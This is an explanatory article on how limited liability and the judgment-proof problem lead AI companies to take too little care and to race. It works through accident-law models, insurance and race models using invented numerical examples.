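# Limited liability, the judgment-proof problem and risk-taking by AI companies in a race

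## What are limited liability and the judgment-proof problem?

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts from their other wealth. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court might award. In either case, victims can be left with part of the cost of an accident. Economists who study accident law have argued that people who escape part of that cost will do too little to prevent the accident. This argument now also applies to companies that build advanced AI, because the worst accidents people fear from that technology would cost far more than any company owns.

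### Liability as a price on harm

Tort law lets the victim of a harm sue whoever caused it. Economists treat it mainly as a source of incentives. If someone enjoys walking her dog and it bites a stranger, the stranger's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it. If the owner has to pay for the bite, she internalises the cost, which means she bears it herself and so takes it into account when deciding what to do. Liability then works much like a price on exposing strangers to the dog.

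The dog's owner can lower her bill by taking more care or by reducing her activity level. Care is spending or effort that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as putting the dog on a leash. Her activity level is how much she engages in the risky activity, if at all, which here is how often she walks the dog. An AI company takes care when it tests a model for dangerous behaviour, and it chooses an activity level when it decides whether to train the model.

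Courts mostly apply one of two rules. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. A firm whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Under a negligence rule, people must pay only if they took less care than the law requires. A driver who hits a cyclist must pay if he was speeding, but not if he was driving carefully.

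Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, uses the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100 to compare liability rules. The expected harm is the loss multiplied by its probability, and courts in the example require moderate care.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Injurer's total cost, strict liability | Injurer's total cost, negligence rule |
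|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because the first 3 spent on care reduces expected harm by 5, while the next 3 reduces it by only 2. A strictly liable injurer also chooses moderate care because his costs are the same as society's. An injurer under the negligence rule does too, because moderate care frees him from all liability.

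The rules lead to different activity levels. Suppose the first outing with the dog is worth 40 to the owner, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. Each outing costs society 13 (3 for care and 10 in expected harm), so two outings are best, and a strictly liable owner stops there. Under the negligence rule, a careful owner never pays for bites, so she goes out three times, because the third outing is worth 9 to her and costs her only 3. With no liability, she takes no care and goes out four times.

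Shavell thinks this excess matters little for activities like mowing a lawn or playing catch, but a good deal for activities like blasting, which stay dangerous after every reasonable precaution. He also points out that courts can enforce only the kinds of care they can observe. For example, a court can establish how fast a driver was going, but can hardly establish how often he looked in the mirror. Both weaknesses look relevant to AI development, because much of the care takes place inside the company and the decision to build a system may create more of the risk than any lapse in building it.

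### What limited liability is for

The arithmetic so far assumes that the injurer can pay. When the injurer is a company, the company owes the damages, and all of its assets are available to pay them. Its owners can lose only what they invested. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, explain that a person who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100. They add that a bank that lends the company $100 is in the same position, since nobody will ask it to put in more money if the company fails.

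Limited liability exists to help companies raise capital from many people who will not run the business. Without it, buying any share would put an investor's house and savings at risk. She would buy into few companies and watch each one closely. She would also have to watch her fellow shareholders, because the less wealth they had, the more of any judgment she might have to pay. Limited liability lets her spread her money over many firms and leave the management to specialists.

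Limited liability also makes shares easy to trade. If shareholders were liable for all of a company's debts, a share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, because the rich buyer would have more for creditors to take, so no single market price could form. Easterbrook and Fischel take this point from earlier work by Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull, and build on it. When shares trade freely at one price, an outsider can buy up a badly run company and replace its managers, and this threat pushes managers to run the company well.

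Limited liability also lets companies take worthwhile risks. When shareholders hold many different stocks, managers can pursue any project that is worth more than it costs on average, even one that will probably fail, because a failure won't ruin the shareholders. Under unlimited liability, managers would turn down some of these projects and society would lose the gains. This is an advantage for research-heavy industries, but only if the costs counted include harm to people outside the company. Limited liability also encourages projects that look profitable only because outsiders bear the worst outcomes.

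These reasons apply best to large companies with scattered shareholders, and are much weaker where a few owners also run the firm, since those owners need no protection from managers they cannot watch. Easterbrook and Fischel observe that almost all the cases in which courts "pierce the corporate veil", meaning that they make the owners pay the firm's debts, involve firms of this second kind.

### Too little wealth to pay

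A person can be judgment-proof without a company or any special legal protection. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000, who will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would treat one that makes him liable for $30,000. He could be an uninsured driver. The remaining $70,000 is a loss to the victim but does not affect the driver's finances.

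Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem often occur together, and people often merge them, but either can exist without the other. A company whose shareholders have limited liability is not judgment-proof if it has enough money to pay for any harm it is likely to cause. General partners in a traditional partnership have no limited liability and must pay the firm's debts from their own pockets, but they become judgment-proof once the debts exceed what they own. Whether a party is judgment-proof depends as much on the size of the harm as on the size of the party. A very large company can pay for a factory fire and still be judgment-proof against a disaster that costs a hundred times its value.

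*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991), which argues against limited liability for accidents, gives a hypothetical case where both apply. A corporation with $2 billion in net assets causes $3 billion of damage. It pays $2 billion and goes bankrupt, and its shares become worthless. The company has too little wealth to pay the last $1 billion, and limited liability prevents the victims from collecting it from the shareholders.

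Abolishing limited liability would therefore shrink the problem without removing it. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that unlimited liability only moves the limit to the point where the shareholders themselves go bankrupt. Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend the present rule, similarly observe that the temptation to take excessive risks exists whenever a person or firm has too few assets to cover its expected liabilities. The two pairs of scholars agree on this despite their opposing views on policy, which is a good reason to distinguish limited liability from the judgment-proof problem. If a harm somewhat exceeds a company's assets, the shareholders' wealth could cover much of the difference. For a harm on a national scale it might not, and then the lack of wealth matters more than the legal rule.

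The shortfall can affect both choices described earlier. Shavell mentions an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it is not worth its risks, and may then spend too little on safety.

### Creditors who can bargain and creditors who cannot

Someone always bears the losses that owners escape. Whether this distorts the company's decisions depends on whether those people could demand payment beforehand.

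Voluntary creditors are those who choose to deal with the company: lenders, suppliers, employees and customers. A lender who thinks a company may fail can charge more interest or insist on contract terms that forbid certain gambles. She has a strong bargaining position because she could buy safe government debt instead. The company therefore pays for its risk in advance through higher interest, which gives it a reason to reduce that risk. Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that there is no externality for these creditors. Their argument doesn't require every lender to be well informed, since a few who understand the business can set the interest rate for the rest.

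Accident victims are involuntary creditors. The company owes them money because it hurt them, and they never had a chance to set terms. People living downwind of a chemical plant can't charge its owners a premium for the risk that the company will be unable to compensate them if its pollution makes them ill. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is a real drawback of limited liability, though they consider it exaggerated. They point out that companies often buy insurance, partly because managers want to avoid bankruptcy, since they can't spread their careers over many firms the way investors spread their savings. An insurer is a voluntary creditor and will charge for risk. But they note that insurance, where a company can get it, will exclude very large losses, so their argument is weakest for catastrophes.

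In an American bankruptcy, Hansmann and Kraakman explain, lenders with security over particular assets collect first, and accident victims share what remains with the ordinary creditors. Suppose a company with $2 billion of assets owes $1.5 billion to secured lenders and then causes $3 billion of harm. At most $500 million is left for the victims. The lenders will have studied the company's risks, but only as far as those risks threatened repayment. It makes no difference to them whether the accident costs $3 billion or $300 billion. Bargaining with lenders therefore limits a company's ordinary business risks but not the part of a disaster that exceeds its assets, because neither side would pay for that part.

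### The self-improvement threshold

AI companies now use their own systems to do some of the research that goes into the next ones. The self-improvement threshold is the point at which AI systems do enough AI research to speed up their own development. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct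 open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

A company that believes crossing the threshold first would give it a lasting lead has a reason to hurry, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Suppose two firms are six months apart and crossing doubles the pace of research. By the time the second firm crosses, the first has done another year's worth of work at the old pace. If each advance then speeds up the next, the gap in capability keeps widening even though the second firm is never more than six months behind. The leader might use that gap to win most of the customers, or to buy computing power that its rival cannot afford. None of this is certain, because rivals can copy ideas and hire away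 staff, and experiments need chips, which faster thinking does not immediately supply.

### Companies and governments

These ideas raise the central question of whether a firm that can lose only its own assets rationally accepts more catastrophic risk than a government that bears the national loss. Even managers who are neither greedy nor careless, and who correctly add up every gain and loss to their company, would leave out the harm it will never pay for. A government is responsible for the country, so in principle it should count all of that loss, including deaths and business closures.

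Governments also have protections, however. Sovereign immunity bars lawsuits against a state in its own or foreign courts unless the state consents or an exception applies. Claims between countries fall under state responsibility, the body of international law on when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. A government may also give little weight to harm beyond its borders.

One proposal to close the gap on the company side is extended liability, meaning any rule that makes others, such as shareholders, lenders or rival firms, pay what the responsible company cannot. Another is compulsory liability insurance, which legally requires a party to hold a set amount of cover for harm to others before it may act. Both work only if someone will be able to pay afterwards and a court will be able to collect. An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that one of these conditions fails,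 with extinction as the extreme case. For such risks, any charge has to come before the catastrophe. It could be imposed after a near miss, which is an incident that causes limited harm but shows that much greater harm was possible.

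## How does a limit on what a firm can lose change the care it takes?

A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has reason to take only as much care as it would if the harm were smaller. Summers (1983) showed this in a simple model of accidents in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*. Shavell (1986) extended the analysis to insurance and to the decision whether to take the risk at all. Economists have since found exceptions, including some in which such a firm takes too much care. Whether these exceptions matter for an AI developer depends on how likely the accident is, how large it is compared with the firm, and what the precautions do.

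### Shavell's model

A firm spends x dollars on care and has an accident with probability p(x). Spending more lowers this probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm L, which is greater than the firm's assets, y. Care does not change the size of the harm, and paying for care does not reduce y.

Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm is as small as possible:

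x + p(x)L

This happens when one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar. In symbols, −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar.

Under strict liability the firm owes L after an accident but can hand over only y. Suppose it is risk neutral, which means that it cares about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. It then minimises

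x + p(x)y

and stops spending when −p′(x)y = 1. Since y is smaller than L, it stops too early. Shavell proves that care rises with the firm's assets, and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

### A worked example

Imagine an AI company that could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. With all sums in billions of dollars, L is 10,000. Without any care the chance of the catastrophe is 10%, and care lowers it according to

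p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/10)

so that every 23 spent on care divides the risk by ten. The company pays for care out of current income that it would otherwise have distributed to shareholders, which is why its assets stay the same. These figures are invented to keep the algebra short.

Society wants to minimise x + 1,000e^(−x/10). Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − 100e^(−x/10) = 0, so x = 10 ln 100 ≈ 46.

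That leaves a risk of 0.1%. A firm with assets y minimises x + 0.1y·e^(−x/10) instead, which gives

1 − 0.01y·e^(−x/10) = 0, so x = 10 ln(y/100).

With assets of 1,000, the firm spends 10 ln 10, or about 23, on care, which cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. With assets of 100, it spends 10 ln 1, which is zero, so the risk stays at 10%.

| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Firm's own cost (care plus expected payment) | Care under a negligence rule |
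|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.1% | 10 | 56 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 39 | 0.2% | 20 | 49 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 1% | 100 | 33 | 23 |
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

If the firm with 1,000 doubled its spending on care from 23 to 46, expected harm would fall from 100 to 10, so society would gain 90 for an extra 23. But the firm's own expected payment would fall only from 10 to 1. A firm that calculates correctly will not spend another 23 to save 9.

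For any firm with assets between 100 and 10,000, the remaining risk is 10/y, so halving the assets doubles the risk. This exact relationship comes from the formula chosen for p(x). How far a real firm's care falls short depends on how quickly extra care stops reducing the risk. If a few cheap precautions removed almost all the danger, even a small firm would buy them. A real company also takes precautions against minor accidents that it can afford to pay for, and some of these make a catastrophe less likely too. The example leaves this out, so it probably understates the care a small firm takes.

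### Whether to run the risk at all

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will also take on some activities it shouldn't. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and y is the firm's assets. It should go ahead only if the benefit exceeds x + p(x)L, where L is the full loss from an accident.

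In the example, the firm with assets of 1,000 will accept any project worth more than 33 to it. Given the care it will take, the project costs society 123, with 23 in care and 100 in expected harm. The firm with assets of 100 will accept a project worth 11, even though the expected harm is 1,000.

This comparison treats the firm's gain as the whole gain to society. Customers often get more from a product than they pay for it. If that is true of advanced AI, some projects that look too dangerous on these figures would be worthwhile, though the last project would be worthwhile only if the benefit to customers were very large.

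### Negligence gives a sharper incentive, up to a point

Suppose that courts apply a negligence rule and require the efficient level of 46. The firm can comply, at a cost of 46 and with no damages to pay, or it can cut corners and be liable, in which case it will choose the same care as under strict liability and bear a total cost of 10 ln(y/100) + 10. The two options cost the same when

10 ln(y/100) + 10 = 10 ln 100, so y = 10,000/e ≈ 3,680.

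A firm with more than 3,680 in assets takes full care, although it could pay for little more than a third of the catastrophe, while a firm with less ignores the standard. Ganuza and Gomez (2003) obtain the same threshold, the harm divided by e, in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, using an example where risk also falls exponentially with spending.

Negligence gives the firm with 5,000 a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, raising its care from 39 to 46 would cost 7 but cut its expected payment by only 5, from 10 to 5, so it doesn't take the extra care. Under negligence, the same 7 eliminates the whole expected payment of 10. Summers and Shavell both concluded that negligence works better when injurers lack assets. This advantage applies only to care, because a careful firm, however rich, will still accept projects worth 47 to it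 when the full cost to society is 56, like the careful dog owner who goes out too often.

Ganuza and Gomez show that courts can make firms below the threshold more careful by requiring less care of them. If the required care for the firm with 1,000 were 33 instead of 46, complying would cost it no more than taking less care. Its care would rise from 23 to 33, and the risk would fall from 1% to about 0.37%. Ganuza and Gomez accept, however, that this approach fails where injurers can manipulate their assets, for example by putting a risky activity into a subsidiary with little capital. An AI company could do that with a dangerous project, so a standard that falls with a firm's wealth would suit AI companies poorly.

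A negligent firm can also avoid paying if it shows that the accident would have happened even with proper care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, add this defence to the model and find that negligence may then do better than strict liability, no better, or worse, depending on the kind of accident. In the worked example, negligence loses its advantage. The defence saves a negligent firm 0.001y, since 0.1% of the time the catastrophe would have happened anyway. Cutting corners then costs less than 46 for every firm with assets below 10,000, so none of them meets the standard. An AI developer could argue that the tests it skipped would not have caught the fault, and victims might find that hard to disprove for a system whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

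### Why a judgment-proof firm declines insurance

An insurer could pay what the firm cannot, but the firm has little reason to buy insurance. Shavell's injurer has $30,000 and could be liable for $100,000, so seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses he would never have had to bear himself.

For the AI company with assets of 1,000, the same share is nine-tenths. Suppose an insurer can see how careful the company is and charges a fair premium, equal to the expected payout. With efficient care, the premium for full cover is 10 and the company's total cost is 56. Without insurance, its total cost is 33. Buying cover would protect the public but leave the company worse off by 23.

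A risk-averse firm, one that will pay to avoid uncertainty, may buy liability insurance. Shavell finds that when the insurer can observe the firm's care, the firm buys no insurance if its assets are below a critical level and full insurance if they are above it. The insured firm also takes efficient care, because its premium depends on how much care it takes. When the insurer cannot observe care, the critical level is higher and a firm above it buys only partial insurance, which leaves it with some reason to avoid accidents.

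Under a negligence rule, the basic model predicts that nobody buys insurance, because anyone can avoid liability by taking due care. Yet *Liability and Liability Insurance*, a study of medical malpractice cover, reports that physicians, who face a negligence rule, typically carry almost complete cover. Its explanation is that courts make mistakes about what counts as negligent, so even careful doctors want protection. AI companies also face uncertainty about what courts will call careful, which could lead them to insure against ordinary lawsuits but gives them much less reason to buy cover for harm far beyond their assets. A government could instead require that cover, which Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, expects to improve care when insurers can observe it.

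### When the money for care would have gone to victims

In the analysis so far, the firm pays for care from one budget and for damages from another. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, call this a two-pocket model. It suits precautions that take effort instead of money, such as watching the road, and firms with a legal cap on their liability. Many firms, however, have one pocket, so the money they spend on safety is no longer available to compensate victims.

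Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that under strict liability a firm of this second type may take too little care or too much. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it would lose any money it hadn't spent on care, so a dollar of care costs it something only when no accident happens. Each dollar of care therefore costs the firm 1 − p(x) dollars on average, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at care level x, and victims in effect pay the rest by receiving less compensation.

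AI developers spend money on safety researchers and on computing time for tests. A developer that funds this work from its investors' capital is spending money it would lose anyway if an accident bankrupted it, which makes care slightly less expensive. This discount is tiny when accidents are rare, at one cent in the dollar for a risk of 1%. When the firm with assets of 1,000 pays for care out of those assets, its care falls from 23.0 to 22.9, because the spending also shrinks what it has left to lose. The firm with assets of 100 runs a 10% risk, so its discount is larger, and it spends 0.9 instead of nothing.

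In the example, only firms with assets between about 10,036 and 10,046, which already exceed the harm, take too much care. They overspend by at most about $10 million on top of $46 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest are right that excessive care can arise even when an accident is very unlikely, but this source of excessive care hardly matters for a rare catastrophe whose harm far exceeds the firm's assets.

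Whether care takes effort or money also affects which liability rule leads to more of it. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the version of negligence in which firms pay only for harm that their negligence caused. He finds that risk-averse injurers take more care under negligence when care takes effort, but that both they and companies take more under strict liability when care costs money. An AI developer is closer to the case where care costs money. The difference would be slight for a rare accident, because it depends on the same small discount, but together with the defence about causation it removes most of the case for preferring negligence on grounds of care.

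Most firms choose monetary and nonmonetary care at once. Friehe and Tabbach, in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, find that such firms may spend too much money on care under either liability rule. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence that an AI company is careful enough overall, because the company could buy plenty of testing and still give the results too little attention.

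### Firms that dislike risk

Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that a judgment-proof injurer may take more care than a richer one if both are risk averse. An injurer who cannot pay for the whole harm would lose everything he has, so he takes more care as his assets grow. Once he can pay in full, the damages are a fixed sum that hurts him less the richer he is, so he may take less care. In Friehe's numerical example the harm is 10, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than those with 15.6 or more.

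Friehe's result applies to injurers whose assets nearly match the harm. For injurers with fewer assets, Friehe agrees with Shavell that care rises with assets, so an AI company that could pay for only a tenth of the harm would still take more care if it had more to lose. It is also unclear how risk averse AI companies are, since their executives may well be more cautious than shareholders who have spread their money over many firms. Risk aversion may raise care overall without closing the gap that limited assets create.

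### Care that limits the damage

The most important exception for AI, which makes the problem worse, involves precautions that reduce the harm from an accident without making one less likely, as lifeboats do. An AI developer might build a reliable way to shut its systems down, limit the number of copies running at once, or arrange to warn the authorities quickly.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that a firm that an accident would bankrupt anyway spends nothing on precautions that only reduce the size of the harm. In their example, a firm has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If it drops a precaution and the harm rises from 120 to 240, its expected payment stays at 10, because it loses everything in either case. If it instead drops a precaution and the chance of an accident rises to 20%, its expected payment doubles to 20. Both changes raise the expected harm to society from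 12 to 24, but the firm has a reason to avoid only the second.

The AI company in the earlier example has assets of 1,000 and a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe that costs 10,000. A shutdown system costing 1 would halve the harm. It would reduce society's expected loss by 50, but the company would gain nothing, because a catastrophe would take its entire 1,000 with or without the system. Under Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's formula, the company would pay for the system only if its assets exceeded 5,100, which is the remaining harm of 5,000 plus 100. The 100 is the cost of the system divided by the probability of a catastrophe, so it rises as the catastrophe becomes less likely. At a risk of 0.1%, it would be 1,000.

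A firm that can choose separately how much to spend on preventing accidents and on limiting their damage may spend too much on the first and nothing on the second, because it is cheaper to make an accident unlikely and go bankrupt if it happens. It overspends on prevention only if its assets could have covered the harm that would remain after proper efforts to limit it. An AI company too small to pay even for that reduced harm would spend too little on prevention and nothing on limiting the damage.

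## Does a race make the problem worse?

A company that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe has reason to take too little care even when it has no competitors. A race makes this worse because a company that hurries may win a valuable prize that would otherwise go to a rival, and a company with little to lose has little reason to give up that chance.

Three things can push an AI company to take too much risk. First, its losses are limited. Second, it may never be held liable for some of the harm it causes. For example, a company worth $40 trillion could pay for a $30 trillion catastrophe, but it would have no financial reason to prevent one if the victims couldn't prove whose system had hurt them. Better law might solve this second problem, but no law can make a company pay money it doesn't have. Third, competing for a prize can make a company hurry even if it would have to pay for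 all the harm it caused.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes harm to third parties as a market failure and treats it as a separate problem from competition. Competition penalizes caution, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two equally matched AI companies compete for a prize worth $2 trillion, and each can go fast or slowly. Going fast adds 20 percentage points to a company's chance of winning. It also raises from 1% to 3% the chance that the company's own system will cause $30 trillion of harm. These figures are invented, like those in the previous section.

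Going fast is worth $0.4 trillion to each company, or 20% of the prize, but it adds $0.6 trillion to the expected harm, or 2% of $30 trillion. A company that had to pay for all the harm would go slowly. But a company with only $0.5 trillion to lose expects the extra risk to cost it $0.01 trillion, so it goes fast. Only a company with more than $20 trillion to lose would go slowly, because 2% of $20 trillion equals the $0.4 trillion gain from going fast.

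Now suppose one of the companies has no competitor. It will win the prize anyway, so speed only brings the prize forward, say by a year. At an interest rate of 3%, getting the prize a year earlier is worth $0.06 trillion.

| Company's situation | Gain from speed ($ trillion) | Expected cost of the extra risk to the company ($ trillion) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, pays for all harm | 0.06 | 0.60 | Slow |
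| No rival, can lose 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Fast |
| One rival, pays for all harm | 0.40 | 0.60 | Slow |
| One rival, can lose 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | Fast |
| One rival, prize of 4, pays for all harm | 0.80 | 0.60 | Fast |

The limit on losses alone would make the company go fast, even without a rival. Without a rival, it would hold back if it had more than $3 trillion to lose. With a rival, it would need to have more than $20 trillion to lose. Rivalry can also cause excessive risk by itself. With a prize of $4 trillion, both companies would go fast even if they had to pay for all the harm, although one of them would win the prize even if both held back.

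When both companies go fast, each has the same 50% chance of winning as when both go slowly, but expected harm rises from $0.6 trillion to $1.8 trillion. If each company has $0.5 trillion to lose, its own expected payment rises by only $10 billion. An agreement to slow down would save the two companies a combined $20 billion in expected payments and spare the public nearly $1.2 trillion in expected harm. The limit on losses therefore makes each company more willing to race and leaves both with little reason to negotiate such an agreement.

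In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that the race compounds the judgment-proof problem, and proposes that rival firms share liability for what the responsible company can't pay. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying he dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". In the example, a company would go fast even without that belief, because speed is worth $0.4 trillion to it whatever its rival does.

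### Owners who keep only the good outcomes

The same temptation exists in ordinary borrowing. Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million and can choose between two projects. One returns $110 million for certain. The other returns either $200 million or nothing, with equal chances. The safe project leaves $10 million for the owners. The gamble leaves them $50 million on average, because they keep $100 million if it succeeds and the lenders bear the loss if it fails. The owners therefore prefer the gamble, even though it returns $10 million less on average.

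Jensen and Meckling described this conflict between owners and lenders in 1976. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, extended it to firms that compete with each other. In their model two firms first decide how much to borrow and then how much to produce. Luck, in the form of demand or costs, then determines their profits. The value of a firm to its owners is

V = ∫ (R − D) f(z) dz, for z from ẑ up to its highest value.

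Here z is luck, f(z) is the probability density of each level of luck, R is operating profit, D is debt, and ẑ is the level of luck the firm needs to repay its lenders in full. Owners get nothing when z is below ẑ, so they ignore those outcomes. More debt raises ẑ, so they ignore more bad outcomes. In what Brander and Lewis consider the normal case, extra output adds most to profit when luck is good, so indebted owners want to produce more. Brander and Lewis compare these owners to a football team that is behind late in the game and takes chances because it can't do worse than lose.

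A firm that borrows more also gains an advantage over its rival, because the rival expects it to produce more and cuts its own output. Each firm therefore has a reason to borrow, but when both do, they produce more and earn less than if neither had.

An AI company's owners can think this way even if the company has no debt, because damages it can't pay have the same effect. But AI companies are less likely to gain the same advantage over rivals. In the two-firm example, neither company slows down when the other goes fast, so both take the extra risk without getting ahead.

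Economists have disputed the link between debt and aggression. Brander and Lewis themselves show that debt makes firms less aggressive when extra output pays best in bad times, and they add that managers who fear for their jobs may become very cautious when debt is high. Their later paper, *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly* (1988), finds that under some kinds of bankruptcy cost, moderate debt makes firms hold back and heavy debt makes them expand. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* models lenders who know less than borrowers and design their contracts accordingly, and the resulting cost of finance makes indebted firms compete less aggressively overall. That objection is a good one for bank loans, but it matters little for unpaid damages because accident victims can't set terms as lenders do.

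### When disaster ruins the racers too

Some models of AI races leave out limited liability and assume that a disaster ruins everyone, including whoever caused it. They show how much risk rivalry alone can create.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

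Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. When μ is 2 and e is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the formulas in the paper give these risks:

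| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's capabilities. When every team can see every capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, which measures how much each team minds another team winning, up to a maximum of complete safety. A leader with a close rival therefore takes fewer precautions than one that is far ahead.

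Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

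In this model e is the loss from coming second as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. If disasters became worse for every team, e would fall and the teams would take more care. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players can each deploy a system worth V to the winner, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π and otherwise does damage D to both players. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

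first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other player: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys if πV exceeds I, however large D is. Suppose I is $1 trillion, π is 90% and D is $30 trillion. Each player will deploy if the system is worth more than $1.1 trillion, although the player that deploys can't expect to break even unless it is worth at least $4.4 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

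The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side is careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careful team makes its own AI safer, whereas in Tan's model, a player who waits achieves nothing because the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Musk's remark fits Tan's assumption. That assumption is plausible if the companies are about equally advanced, but less so if the rival is a year behind, since the company that waits could spend that year on safety.

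Tan also adds liability to the model. A charge that only the first to deploy pays doesn't cancel out, so it makes both players more reluctant to go first. To make a player take into account the damage to both sides, the charge must be 2D, or $60 trillion in the example. Tan accepts that no company or state could set aside that much before deployment, though a smaller charge would still help. Even then, a player might knowingly forfeit the money to win. Liability can therefore counteract a race in principle, but the judgment-proof problem limits how large the charge can be.

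### How the causes multiply

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the combined effect of rivalry and harm to others. The model covers the period in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss. Gan calls the loss it ignores the hazard externality.

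A lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. The table shows the minimum reduction the lab requires in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.

| What the labs respond to | Reduction required for one month's delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule that maximises their joint value | 0.25% | 6% |
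| The hazard externality, without a contest | 0.75% | 12% |
| The contest, without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 33% |
| Both | 8.3% | 75% |

The hazard externality multiplies the required reduction by 3 and the contest multiplies it by 11, for a combined factor of 33. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning, weighs three times as much against that hazard.

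The probabilities are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the difference on average, compared with 65% in the main case. The multiplication is more reliable than these figures because it follows from the structure of the model.

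Gan counts only the labs' own losses. A judgment-proof company that could harm the public counts a much smaller share of the total harm. The companies in the two-firm example have $0.5 trillion to lose and could cause $30 trillion of harm, so they count one-sixtieth of the harm and give any gain from speed sixty times as much weight relative to it as they should.

Extra competitors add to the danger in Gan's model, as they do in most cases examined by Armstrong and colleagues. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. These figures assume that extra labs don't add to the hazard when everyone works at the same pace. If each lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

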